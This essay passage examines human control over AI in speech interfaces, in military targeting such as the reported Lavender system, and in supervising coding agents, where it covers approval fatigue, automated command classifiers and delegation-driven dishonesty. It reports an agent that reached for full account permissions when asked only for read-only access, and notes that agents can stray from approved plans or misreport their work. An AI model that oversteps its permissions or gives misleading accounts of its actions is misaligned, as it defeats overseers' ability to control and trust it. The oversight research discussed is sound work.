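If a user had no real chance to correct an error, most of the responsibility lies with others. A developer that weights the language model's predictions heavily and provides no way to retract a sentence has made foreseeable mistakes hard to fix. A clinic that knows this and still accepts one-word consent through the device shares the blame.

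### Feeling in control and being in control

Users' own accounts are few and mixed. Maslen and Rainey mention "estrangement" among users of a robotic arm, who could feel distant from an action even though the device had done what they intended. But they cite interviews that Frederic Gilbert and colleagues published in 2017 with six people with epilepsy, whose implants warned them of seizures. Some felt more in control of their lives, while others were distressed and felt they had lost control. These implants only gave advice, so the interviews are only indirect evidence about devices that share control of an action.

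A person's sense of agency, the feeling of causing an action, can also be mistaken. A user may feel fully in charge of a cursor that the copilot is stopping for him, or feel that a movement he controlled was not his own. Asking users how they feel is necessary, but it can't replace measuring what the software contributed.

In *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Nagarajan (2026) argues that task scores can rise while the user's control falls. If a robotic arm reaches a cup because the AI dominated the movement, the score improves, but it is unclear whose action it was. Nagarajan is most concerned about systems that keep adapting to their users. Such a system may show what Nagarajan calls "neuroadaptive overfitting", getting better at a short-term measure, such as speed or how readily users accept its suggestions, but worse at something they care about more, such as helping them say what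 they mean.

A tired user might accept the suggestion "I'm fine" because correcting it takes too long. A system that learns from what she accepts would then suggest "I'm fine" more often, and its acceptance rate would rise even as she gave her real answers less often. Users' ratings of Claude's advice had a similar weakness.

Nagarajan's paper is conceptual, but it proposes a useful experiment. Researchers would keep the decoded brain signals the same, vary only the AI assistance, and compare task scores with measures such as users' ratings of authorship. Nagarajan also cites research on brain-controlled robots in which more automation reduced users' workload, while shared control better preserved their agency, particularly when the decoding was uncertain. If that result holds up, the AI should not simply take over whenever the signal gets weak, even though that is when its help raises task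 scores most.

### What the remedies cost

A screen could show doubtful words in grey, which takes almost no time. But the user has to watch the screen as well as the person she is talking to, and listeners may start to discount everything she says. The display also helps only if the system's probabilities are accurate. In the nurse's case, "73%" would be a useful warning, but a badly calibrated system might show 95%.

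Suppose the user has to confirm the word "now" before the device says it, and the device reads her confirmation or rejection correctly 95% of the time. If errors in reading her response are independent of errors in guessing the word, the words it says are right about 98% of the time, instead of 73% without confirmation. But the device rejects about 29% of its first guesses, and she has to try again.

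Confirming every sentence would make conversation tedious, so selective confirmation is more promising. If 100 remarks take five seconds each and each confirmation takes three, confirming them all raises the total from 500 seconds to 800, while confirming only the ten most doubtful or important adds 30 seconds. These figures are invented, and Nagarajan does not provide measured ones.

Maslen and Rainey want users to be able to veto synthetic speech by stopping it partway through. A veto doesn't delay correct output, and it works well for a long sentence or a slow robotic arm, but a word like "now" is over before anyone can react. Users therefore also need a quick way to retract what the device has said, such as a distinct tone that signals listeners to disregard the last sentence. A veto also requires users to monitor the device constantly, which was hard for the industrial operators Bainbridge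 described, even though they didn't have to hold a conversation at the same time.

Nagarajan proposes that a BCI vary its help with the strength of the brain signals, the stakes, and the user's tiredness and goals. It would act quickly when the intention is clear and little is at stake, offer alternatives when it is less sure, and ask or hold back when a mistake could be serious. Recognising the stakes is difficult for the software, because the word "now" looks much the same whether the user is answering a question about surgery or lunch. Users could set the level themselves, choosing generous help for jokes among friends and strict confirmation with doctors. Some will prefer speed even then, and Nagarajan accepts that this can be a reasonable choice.

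### Should AI fade from its user's awareness?

Most of these remedies make the user notice the software, but designers often try to make technology so smooth that people forget it is there. In *The reappearing tool*, Wheeler (2018) argues against this aim for some kinds of AI. He calls a tool "transparent" when its user stops noticing it, whether or not anyone understands how it works. A carpenter absorbed in hammering attends to the task and not the hammer, and a blind person feels the pavement through her cane.

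AI could also become a tool that people use without noticing it, for instance in glasses that label what the wearer sees. But neural networks sometimes classify things very differently from people. In one experiment, researchers altered pictures of cars so slightly that a person could not see the difference, yet a network no longer classified them as cars. Someone who has stopped noticing the software may act on such errors without realising it.

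Wheeler raises another worry for those who accept Clark and Chalmers's extended mind thesis. If tools can become part of the mind only when they are transparent, meaning that people use them without noticing them, then making AI transparent brings its strange classifications closer to being the user's own unconscious beliefs, and others might judge her for them. He recommends AI that people notice without stopping what they are doing, as drivers notice a road sign.

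In a later essay, *Between Transparency and Intrusion in Smart Machines*, Wheeler describes a device on a supermarket trolley that used lights to show how far a product had travelled and a face to show how the shopper's choices compared with other people's. Shoppers found it intuitive, although it slowed them down, and they checked more alternatives when the face was neutral or unhappy. The delay was probably part of the benefit, because shoppers used the time to think.

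Naeem and Hauser (2024), in *Should We Discourage AI Extension?*, reply that people can stop noticing an AI system and still be protected from its errors. They imagine Saira, a blind woman whose earpiece names the objects in front of her. After a year she no longer notices the voice, only the objects it names. If the device fails to mention her kitchen table, she can notice because she knows the table is there. They argue that this sensitivity to failure can come from long use or from understanding the device. They add that users would never stop noticing a very unreliable earpiece, because it would keep letting them bump into things.

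They recommend that AI systems state their confidence and fail in obvious ways, and they accept that a system prone to many subtle errors should stay noticeable. Their position is fairly close to Wheeler's. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how often users would catch a mistake, which experiments could measure. Smart, Andrada and Clowes reject the premise that a tool must be transparent to become part of the mind. If they are right, that weakens Wheeler's argument about whose beliefs the errors are, but an unnoticed error can still do harm regardless of whose it is.

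The user of a speech interface seems well placed to catch errors when she knows exactly what she wants to say. A patient who meant "no" will recognise "now" as wrong immediately. If her intention is hazy, she has nothing definite to compare the words with, and she may not notice if the device says she is "disappointed" when she would have settled on "angry". Naeem and Hauser's defence is therefore weakest for small changes of meaning, which are also the errors a fluent language model makes hardest to notice.

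### UNESCO's recommendation

In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, the first global standard of its kind. It calls for special protection of neural data and explicit consent to its use. It advises against non-therapeutic uses on children and warns employers against using neurotechnology to monitor workers' productivity. The Recommendation is not legally binding, so its effect depends on whether and how governments implement it.

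The recommendation addresses mental privacy as well as control and authorship. These concerns can conflict. A speech interface that stores a user's past conversations can predict her words better, but it also gives the company an intimate record of what she said and perhaps of what she decided not to say. A developer could reduce the conflict by keeping the data on the user's own device and letting her delete it, though the predictions would be somewhat less accurate. The recommendation's general principles don't settle whether a nurse may act on the word "now", so hospitals will need their own rules for taking consent through a speech interface.

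## Target recommendations in war: opaque advice and human control

An officer who approves a target recommended by software often cannot check it the way a patient can check her speech interface, by comparing its output with what she meant to say. The person best placed to point out a mistake is the one the strike will kill.

Military decision-support systems analyse intelligence and recommend targets, but a person formally decides whether to attack. Autonomous weapons, by contrast, select and attack targets without further human intervention. The best-known decision-support system is Lavender, which the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. Israeli intelligence officers told journalists that reviewers often approved its recommendations in about 20 seconds. The military denies using AI to identify militants. If the officers' account is right,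 reviewers approved each target without real control over the decision, although the commanders who set the terms of the review may well have had that control.

### What journalists reported and what the military disputes

On 3 April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham described Lavender, a target recommendation system, in the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, drawing on interviews with six intelligence officers. Emelie Andersin, a legal researcher at Leiden University, summarises the reporting in the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*. The system learned from data on known members of armed groups, then scored other Palestinians in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to one. It recommended at least 37,000 targets in the first six weeks of the war.

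According to the extract on Longreads (2024), officers did not have to find out why Lavender had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence. One officer reported normally spending about 20 seconds on each target, just to check that it was a man. Officers did this despite knowing that the system made errors in about 10% of cases, according to the report as quoted in Truthdig's *Israel Using AI to Write Kill Lists in Gaza*.

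The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) replied that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that the IDF has no AI system that identifies militants or predicts who is one. The version published by The Guardian, *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), opens with the IDF calling some of the claims baseless.

| | Officers quoted by +972 | IDF |
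|---|---|---|
| What Lavender produces | Recommended targets | Cross-referenced intelligence, not a list of people to attack |
| What reviewers must check | Often only that the target is male | That each target meets the legal definition, through an independent examination |
| Time for each review | About 20 seconds in some cases | Not stated |

The two accounts conflict directly over what the software does, but less over the review, because the IDF described what its directives require and the officers described what they did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) also finds the accounts partly consistent, and asks what checks follow the software's initial analysis of the data.

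The evidence is limited. Fortune (2024) had not verified the anonymous officers' claims, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that outsiders can't fully judge them without access to the systems. Other work supports parts of the officers' account. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. An NZ Herald article based on more than a dozen interviews reports that some insiders thought automation had made it easier to generate large numbers of targets, including low-level militants. Neither finding establishes how long reviews took, and Andersin's later legal analysis still relies on the 2024 reporting for that.

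At 20 seconds each, one person could review 37,000 recommendations in about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take about 6,200 hours, or roughly six weeks for 18 people working eight hours a day. Even ten minutes may be far too little to establish that someone belongs to an armed group, but a shortage of staff can't explain 20-second checks if an army could find 18 more reviewers.

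Checking a target's sex also catches very few errors. Suppose 10 of 100 recommendations are wrong and one of those 10 people is a woman. The check removes her and leaves 9 errors among 99 targets, so the error rate falls from 10% to 9.1%.

The 10% figure depends on what counts as an error. Andersin cites insiders who said the military had widened its definition of a Hamas operative, so that the system picked up police and civil defence workers. If the military measured errors against the wider definition, it would have counted some of these people as correct identifications.

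### What opacity does to the reviewer

Wood and Rebera (2026) argue in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that systems that learn from large amounts of data are usually opaque even to their developers. Engineers may also retrain a model every few weeks, before anyone has finished studying the old version.

An opaque system's errors are hard to predict. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs by looking for snow in the background. A user who knew the program's success rate but not its reliance on snow would not know to distrust it when a husky stood in snow.

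An average error rate for targets doesn't show which recommendations are weak. Suppose 80 of 100 recommendations rest on strong evidence and 2 of them are wrong, while the other 20 rest on a coincidence, such as owning a phone that once belonged to a militant, and 8 of those are wrong. The overall error rate is 10%. A reviewer could cut it to 2.5% by discarding the 20 weak cases, but only if the system gives the reasons for each recommendation and not just a name.

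Opacity also makes a lucky recommendation look like a sound one. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt an example about a tennis fan who sees Federer win a televised Wimbledon final and concludes that he is this year's champion. The broadcaster is actually showing last year's match because rain has stopped play. Federer does go on to win, so the fan is right only by luck. An officer is also right only by luck if the software marks a man because of his second-hand phone and he happens to be a militant. Anyone who later counts that case as a success will trust the method more than they should.

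Finally, the officer can't give reasons for the decision. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage. A high score doesn't explain why this man was a lawful target. Andersin warns that a misleadingly high score may also discourage a commander from questioning the recommendation. The IDF points out that the law judges a commander by the information available before the strike rather than by the result. This is fair to commanders who must decide under uncertainty, but it is a weak defense for one who could have looked at the evidence and didn't.

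### Can trained judgement make up for opacity?

Wood and Rebera argue that good character and trained judgement can offset many of these problems. They draw on Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, the ability to see what a situation calls for when no rule settles it. A targeting system may correctly identify an enemy soldier but miss that he is bathing, a fact that might make a person hesitate to kill him even if the law allows it. Engineers can't train a system on every such fact, but armies already teach people to notice what matters in a situation.

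They think people can also learn to judge the system itself, as an animal handler learns to read an animal's behaviour. An experienced user would recognise the signs that a system is reaching the limits of what it does well.

Their most practical proposal treats judgement as a resource that people use up. Under it, a commander should use an opaque system only if she would otherwise run out of the judgement she needs for other decisions, and neither her colleagues nor more predictable software can relieve her. In their example, a commander can cope with an enemy's mobilisation but expects to be overwhelmed if a new front opens. She might then let software launch interceptors at incoming missiles and save her attention for harder choices. She shouldn't deploy a system she doesn't understand well enough to set limits on, and superiors should withhold opaque systems from officers with poor judgement.

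This kind of training can help an officer see when to refuse, but it can't supply facts the officer hasn't seen. Wood and Rebera imagine software that flags someone as a threat while security staff can see on video that the person is unarmed. The staff catch the error because a weapon would be visible. Membership of an armed group usually isn't visible, so even a very wise reviewer would need the intelligence file and time to read it.

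The comparison with animal handlers has a similar weakness. A handler sees the dog follow a false trail and learns from it, but an officer who approves a strike may never learn whether the man killed was a militant. One of the insiders Andersin quotes said that nothing was in place to detect such mistakes. In 2009, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, concluded that it is trustworthy only where the environment is regular and people get good feedback on their judgements. Without that feedback, years of approving strikes could make an officer more confident but no better at the work.

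The idea of using software to conserve human judgement suits a commander under missile attack, where the enemy sets the pace, better than an army choosing whom to bomb. Insiders said that in Gaza the military itself wanted as many targets as possible, quickly. An army that demands more decisions than its officers can make carefully can't use their overload to justify relying on the software, because it could choose to attack fewer targets.

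Wood and Rebera expect rare use of opaque systems to limit deskilling. They imagine a meter of judgement that runs from 100 to 0, and say that someone who has delegated tasks should end the day near 0, because otherwise they delegated unnecessarily. But this leaves nothing in reserve for an emergency, and it relies on tired people to measure their own tiredness. Wood and Rebera also admit that they have no sure remedy if people always delegate the same task first, which is a risk when a system recommends targets faster than any analyst can. Their argument is a sound case for adding judgement to technical and institutional safeguards, which is how they present it, but it does little to justify an army relying on judgement without those safeguards.

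### The objection that people are opaque too

People can't fully explain their own judgements either, and the practical wisdom that Wood and Rebera praise is hard to write down. If an army may act on an experienced analyst's hunch, it is not obvious why it should be forbidden to act on a neural network's score. A soldier quoted in the London Review of Books expressed "much more trust in a statistical mechanism" and added, "The machine did it coldly." A grieving or exhausted analyst may judge worse than a well-tested program.

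The objection defeats any demand that a targeting system be completely transparent, since no person meets that standard. But a reviewer can ask an analyst which photograph or intercepted call a conclusion rests on, and a second analyst can check that material even if the first is wrong about their own thought process. Lavender's reviewers reportedly worked without such evidence. An army can give it to reviewers without explaining how a network works internally.

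Machine errors can also spread further, because a flaw in a model can affect thousands of recommendations, while one analyst's odd assumption affects only the cases that analyst handles. The difference is one of degree, since analysts can share a prejudice, especially just after an attack on their country.

### Meaningful human control

In the 2010s, campaigners and governments debating autonomous weapons called for "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven defined it by adapting a theory of moral responsibility from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that a person is responsible for an action only if the process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. A man with a severe fear of open spaces doesn't meet the first condition if he sees every reason to help someone injured in the street but is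 unable to go out. A brainwashed person doesn't meet the second, because the process behind their behaviour responds to reasons but isn't their own.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply these two requirements to people and machines acting together, and call them tracking and tracing. Control requires both. Having a person "in the loop" isn't enough, because that person might just press a button when a light comes on.

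### Tracking: would the decision change if the facts did?

The tracking condition requires a system, including the people who operate it, to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. To make this precise, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose an officer uses some method to find out whether children are present at a target. The method tracks that fact if:

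- it would report children if they were there, and
- it would not report children if they were not there.

The method has to work in a range of possible situations, not only the actual one. It can sometimes fail, as long as it is reliable enough for its purpose. The officer's reasons must also affect what happens, so that the attack stops if children turn up.

For Lavender, the main fact to track is whether a man is a lawful target. Suppose the software marks a civilian because of his phone. A reviewer who checks only that he is male would approve him whether he was a civilian or a militant, so the review does nothing to protect him. An officer could personally approve all 37,000 recommendations this way and let through every civilian man among them.

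The software itself tracked membership to some extent, if about nine in ten of its recommendations were correct. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set no numerical threshold for reliability, because how reliable a system must be depends on its purpose. A 10% error rate might be tolerable in software that sorts post, but it is very hard to defend when each error could kill a civilian.

By the IDF's account, the system could meet the condition, because analysts would examine the recommendations themselves and catch mistakes. How often they rejected a recommendation would be one useful test. If a tenth of the recommendations were wrong and analysts rejected almost none, their examinations were missing most of the mistakes.

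The condition doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses an unreliable weapon in an unlawful attack can still have control, because the weapon serves her reasons, even though they are bad. If senior Israeli officers knew the error rate and accepted it for the sake of speed, the system may have tracked their priorities quite well. They would then be responsible for a wrongful choice and could not claim that they had lost control.

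### Tracing: who understood the system and their own part in it?

The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that people may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. Their responsibility may come from an earlier decision, as a drunk driver's comes from the decision to drink before driving.

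The same person has to understand both a weapon's limits and their own responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know the limits but assume that commanders will allow for them, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody intends harm, but no single person understands both, which leaves a responsibility gap.

The reviewing officers in Abraham's account knew roughly how often Lavender was wrong but not in which cases, so they understood too little to control its effects. They also may not have felt the decisions were theirs, since they reportedly treated the output "as if it were a human decision". Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, argues that this lack of ownership is the more urgent problem. In Khomkhunsorn's view, society can usually find someone to blame for harm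 done with AI, but the people involved often don't see the outcome as their own or feel obliged to explain it, because relying on automation creates a "moral buffer" between them and their actions.

A senior commander who knew the error rate, approved the 20-second review and understood the consequences would satisfy the tracing condition. So there may be no responsibility gap in the reported case, and responsibility seems to lie with whoever decided how little the reviewers had to check.

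This doesn't excuse the reviewers completely. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that users should find out in advance whether a system will let them do their duty, as a pilot should check a plane before take-off. They add that designers must not make this unduly difficult. An officer who knew that 20 seconds was too short could have objected, though a junior officer in wartime has limited power to change a procedure and may suffer for trying.

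Control also doesn't depend on how close a person is to the attack. Peter Asaro and other critics of autonomous weapons want a human to decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda replies that commanders can keep control by following proper targeting procedures before they deploy the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control can work at a distance, but doubt that official procedures alone give commanders a good enough understanding of their weapons. On their account, a well-tested interceptor that fires at missiles over open sea without anyone approving each shot could be under better control than Lavender with an officer approving every name.

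### Whom people blame

*In the loop, out of sync* (2026) reports two online experiments on how ordinary people assign blame when an AI system makes a fatal mistake. The 780 participants across both experiments read about Astra, an AI system that wrongly gave a hospital patient low priority. The patient later died. Participants then rated the responsibility of Astra, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

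The first experiment, with 260 people, varied the nurse's role. In one version the nurse had to authorise the system's decisions, in another the nurse could step in when necessary, and in a third nobody had control after the hospital switched the system on. Participants rated the nurse almost the same in the first two versions. In the third, ratings of the nurse, the IT staff and the board all changed markedly, with the nurse's changing most, while ratings of Astra stayed about the same.

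The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the system met the tracking and tracing conditions. When it did not, participants put more blame on the IT staff and the board. The researchers describe this effect as pronounced, but it explained only about 2% of the remaining variation in ratings of the IT staff and 3% for the board. Participants blamed the nurse about as much in either case, with no detectable difference, which would make it easy for a hospital to use her as a moral crumple zone when its system is badly designed for human control.

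These results are only indirect evidence of what might happen after a mistaken strike. Everyone in the hospital wanted the patient to live, whereas an officer who approves a strike means to kill someone and acts within a chain of command. The public may never learn who approved the strike or what software recommended it, and people may judge their own country's soldiers more leniently than an enemy's. A military court would also apply legal rules that the participants didn't have.

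People saw little difference between an operator who must approve a decision and one who can only step in. This finding is the most likely to carry over to war because it doesn't depend on anything medical. Researchers could test this by replacing the triage error with a mistaken strike and recruiting both soldiers and civilians, preferably in several countries. Even then, they would learn only whom people blame, and people may blame the wrong person.

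### The US–China understanding of November 2026

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television the next day that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He added that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions".

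AsiaOne cites only Bessent's spoken remarks as evidence of the agreement, and no written statement from either government. Stan (2026) reported in *‘Always under human control’* that China's account of the leaders' talks in September used the more general phrase "always under human control". Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. A narrower but clearer commitment came in November 2024, when the White House stated in writing that Xi and President Joe Biden had met and affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

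In September 2026, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). These measures could stop a mistaken strike from escalating into a wider conflict, but they would not prevent the deaths caused by the strike itself.

Bessent's wording leaves the scope of the November understanding unclear. A rule about "any military decisions" would cover every strike, but he also said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", which might cover only the order to begin a campaign. On either reading, an officer who spends 20 seconds checking that a target is male is "involved", so both governments could keep the promise and still use a system like Lavender in the way its critics describe. A stricter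 agreement could specify what evidence the officer must see and how much time they must have. But it would be hard to verify because neither government is likely to let the other inspect classified records of how its officers choose targets.

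## AI agents at work: delegation, approval and the legal duty of oversight

A person who supervises an AI agent at work makes many small decisions, nearly all about harmless actions, and may have to spot the one action that would delete a customer database. These decisions are smaller than those of an Israeli officer reviewing Lavender's recommendations, who decided on one name at a time.

In a test by Anthropic, people approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, and did worse the longer they worked. There is much less evidence that supervising agents permanently erodes the abilities needed to supervise them. Experiments show that people cheat more when they can delegate a task to AI, especially when they only have to give it a goal. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems, but it sets no minimum for how many errors they must catch.

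### What changes when AI acts

A user who asks a chat assistant how to free up disk space gets suggestions and deletes the files herself. An agent given the same goal searches the folders, decides which files are old, writes a command to delete them, runs it and reports back. The user may approve every step, only the risky ones, the plan at the start, or just the result. Approving every step interrupts her constantly, and a single command may make little sense out of context. If she checks only the result, any damage has already happened.

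A good result can also hide a bad action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which someone asked its coding agent, Claude Code, to set up read-only access to billing data. The agent tried to use a role with full control of the account, but an automated check stopped it. Without the check, the person could have read the billing data as planned and might never have noticed the extra permissions.

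Agents now finish a good deal of work without help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how the company's own researchers use them. In October 2026, agents completed without human intervention an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

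Other workplaces may get different results, since researchers at a leading AI company chose which tasks to hand over. At these rates, a supervisor who delegates ten of the shorter tasks can expect four or five to succeed unaided, and still has to find out which ones.

### How often people approve without looking

By default, Claude Code used to ask before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reports that users approved 93% of these requests, and the company's August article gives a figure of 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since a perfectly attentive reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if one in a thousand were dangerous. But many users had stopped reviewing requests altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the requests.

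The Decoder reports that new users of the agent automatically approved everything in about 20% of sessions, while those with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5%. Anthropic's explanation is that they stop approving each step and intervene when something goes wrong. That may be a sensible way to supervise, but the interruption rate doesn't measure how many problems they miss. Heavy users may also have trusted the agent more from the start.

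Surveys and incident reports suggest that convenience plays a large part in how people approve AI agents' actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 130 of 203 developers (64%) said they often approved at least one kind of agent action without close review. Developers who inspected the exact changes to their code were less likely to skip close review of actions such as reading secret files. But most review habits had no clear link to how people handled approvals, so a developer who reads every line of an agent's code may still let the agent run risky commands. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust, so a company could be wrong to assume they mean users want fewer checks.

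Approval requests are often uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request gave too little information to judge (some fell into both groups). A request to run a file called "setup.py", for example, looks routine, but a user who approves it formally authorises whatever code the file contains without knowing what it does.

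### A test with dangerous commands

To measure how well people review permission requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command did no harm. The company then gave the same commands to auto mode, in which an automated check called a classifier decides whether an action may go ahead.

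The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, and auto mode blocked 89%. Anthropic's figures also imply how often the two agreed:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding a tester's review to the automated check would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue could explain the drop, but the testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

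The testers were not working on their own projects, so developers with their own data at risk might do better. The comparison is also incomplete without the false alarm rate, because a check that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. At one client company, Gusto, about 10% of sessions included at least one block.

Anthropic published the test to justify making auto mode the default, and it has a commercial interest in the result. It reports that business customers who adopted auto mode produced about 25% more finished code changes. Even so, the testers caught only 13.6% of the commands. If they had caught four times as many, they would still have missed nearly half.

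The automated check also changes who is responsible. When the company's own classifier lets a command through, the company can't point to the user's approval, because it has made, at least in part, the decision that the user used to make. Anthropic still prudently advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but this leaves users with the rare, difficult cases after automation has taken away their everyday practice, as Bainbridge described in industrial plants.

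### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI agents makes people worse at overseeing them. Agents choose their own steps, so nobody can test every sequence in advance, and someone has to watch them work. That person must follow plans, commands and explanations that appear faster than anyone can read them, while trying to do her own job. She tires and starts to approve the agent's actions out of habit. Because the agent does the work, she also gradually loses the expertise she would need to notice its mistakes.

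They think training could make this worse, much as training on users' ratings can encourage sycophancy. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training on their approvals will reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Later users will then find errors even harder to spot.

The evidence for this argument is stronger for effects within a working session than for lasting loss of skill. Automation bias and approval fatigue are well documented, and Anthropic's test fits the pattern. On lasting loss of skill, Mitchell and colleagues rely on research on other kinds of automation, programmers' accounts of their own experience, and early findings that people had lower brain connectivity while writing essays with a language model. Lower connectivity during a task doesn't show that someone has lost an ability. The evidence lacks a study that follows people for months as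 they supervise agents and tests whether they catch fewer errors than before. The training loop is a prediction, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential".

Fatigue and lost skill also need different remedies. A tired reviewer may recover after a break, but one who has forgotten how databases work needs months of practice. Skill may erode from a lack of hands-on work rather than from supervision itself. If so, a programmer who supervises agents four days a week and writes code on the fifth may stay competent. Someone who never learned to do the work is in a worse position, as were the programmers in Anthropic's earlier trial who had an assistant write all their code.

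Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a plan is under way. This difference doesn't rule out adaptation, and the experienced Claude Code users who interrupt more often may already be adapting. To find out, researchers would have to plant errors in the work of new and experienced users and compare how many each group catches.

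### Which safeguards look promising?

Mitchell and colleagues propose more than a dozen measures, some for developers of agents and others for organisations that use them. The measures include forced pauses, limits on what an agent may do alone, training, breaks and regular work without AI.

Extra friction could easily backfire, because too many requests are already part of the problem. Asking for approval less often, and about more important decisions, would help more. A developer who spends five seconds on each of 200 requests uses about 17 minutes a day, enough time to examine eight important decisions for two minutes each. Mitchell and colleagues similarly argue for reserving attention for decisions that need human judgement and reviewing related actions together. *Let the Agent Do It?* adds that requests should indicate whether an action can be undone, which would help users decide which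 ones to examine closely.

Users seem to engage more with larger decisions. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of individual requests. Many of these rejections may have been about taste rather than danger. Mitchell and colleagues describe experienced developers who treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for the agent's later actions, but an agent can depart from its plan or give a misleading account of what it did. Approving plans therefore works best if software also keeps the agent within the approved limits.

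People can defer to an agent on matters of judgement too. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favour, and the analysts went with that option 86% of the time. Had the agent had no influence, they would have done so about half the time at most. Reasonable experts could disagree about these choices, so the figure measures influence, not error. But analysts may be endorsing the agent's decisions on important matters while believing the decisions are their own.

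To address this problem, Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people record their own view before they see the agent's. This takes time, and people may dislike it, since early evidence suggests that users prefer systems that don't discourage overreliance. It would be most useful for a few consequential choices, such as which patients to exclude from an analysis.

Their most useful proposal is to plant known errors in an agent's output and count how many the overseer catches. This measures oversight directly, whereas approval rates and review times are only indirect evidence. It might also keep people alert, because participants in Parasuraman's flight simulation monitored an automated system better when its reliability varied. However, employees may learn to recognise the planted errors, and managers could use the scores to punish individuals. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such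 monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance. An employer could reduce the danger by reporting results only for whole teams and by assuming at first that a low catch rate is due to the workload or the interface.

None of this will do much good if the employer rewards only speed. Mitchell and colleagues therefore want organisations to drop targets that discourage scrutiny and stop relying on overseers who benefit from the output they approve.

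### Delegation and dishonesty

Overseers may also have a reason not to look closely, because an agent's misconduct can be profitable. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* describes 13 studies, with more than 8,000 participants, that Nils Köbis and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. Many of the studies used a standard honesty test in which participants see a die roll and report the result, earning more money for higher numbers. Honest reports of a fair die would average 3.5, so someone who always reports a six claims 71% more.

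Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had an AI system report for them and instructed it in one of three ways.

| How the roll was reported | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | Reported the number | 95% |
| AI following rules | Specified what to report for each roll | About 75% |
| AI trained on examples | Chose data from an honest, a partly dishonest or a fully dishonest player | About half |
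| AI given a goal | Chose a point on a seven-point scale from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | 12–16% |

The less explicitly people had to ask for a lie, the more of them cheated. To cheat, a participant writing rules had to tell the system, for example, to report a six when the die showed a two, while a participant using the scale could ask for profit and let the system misreport the rolls.

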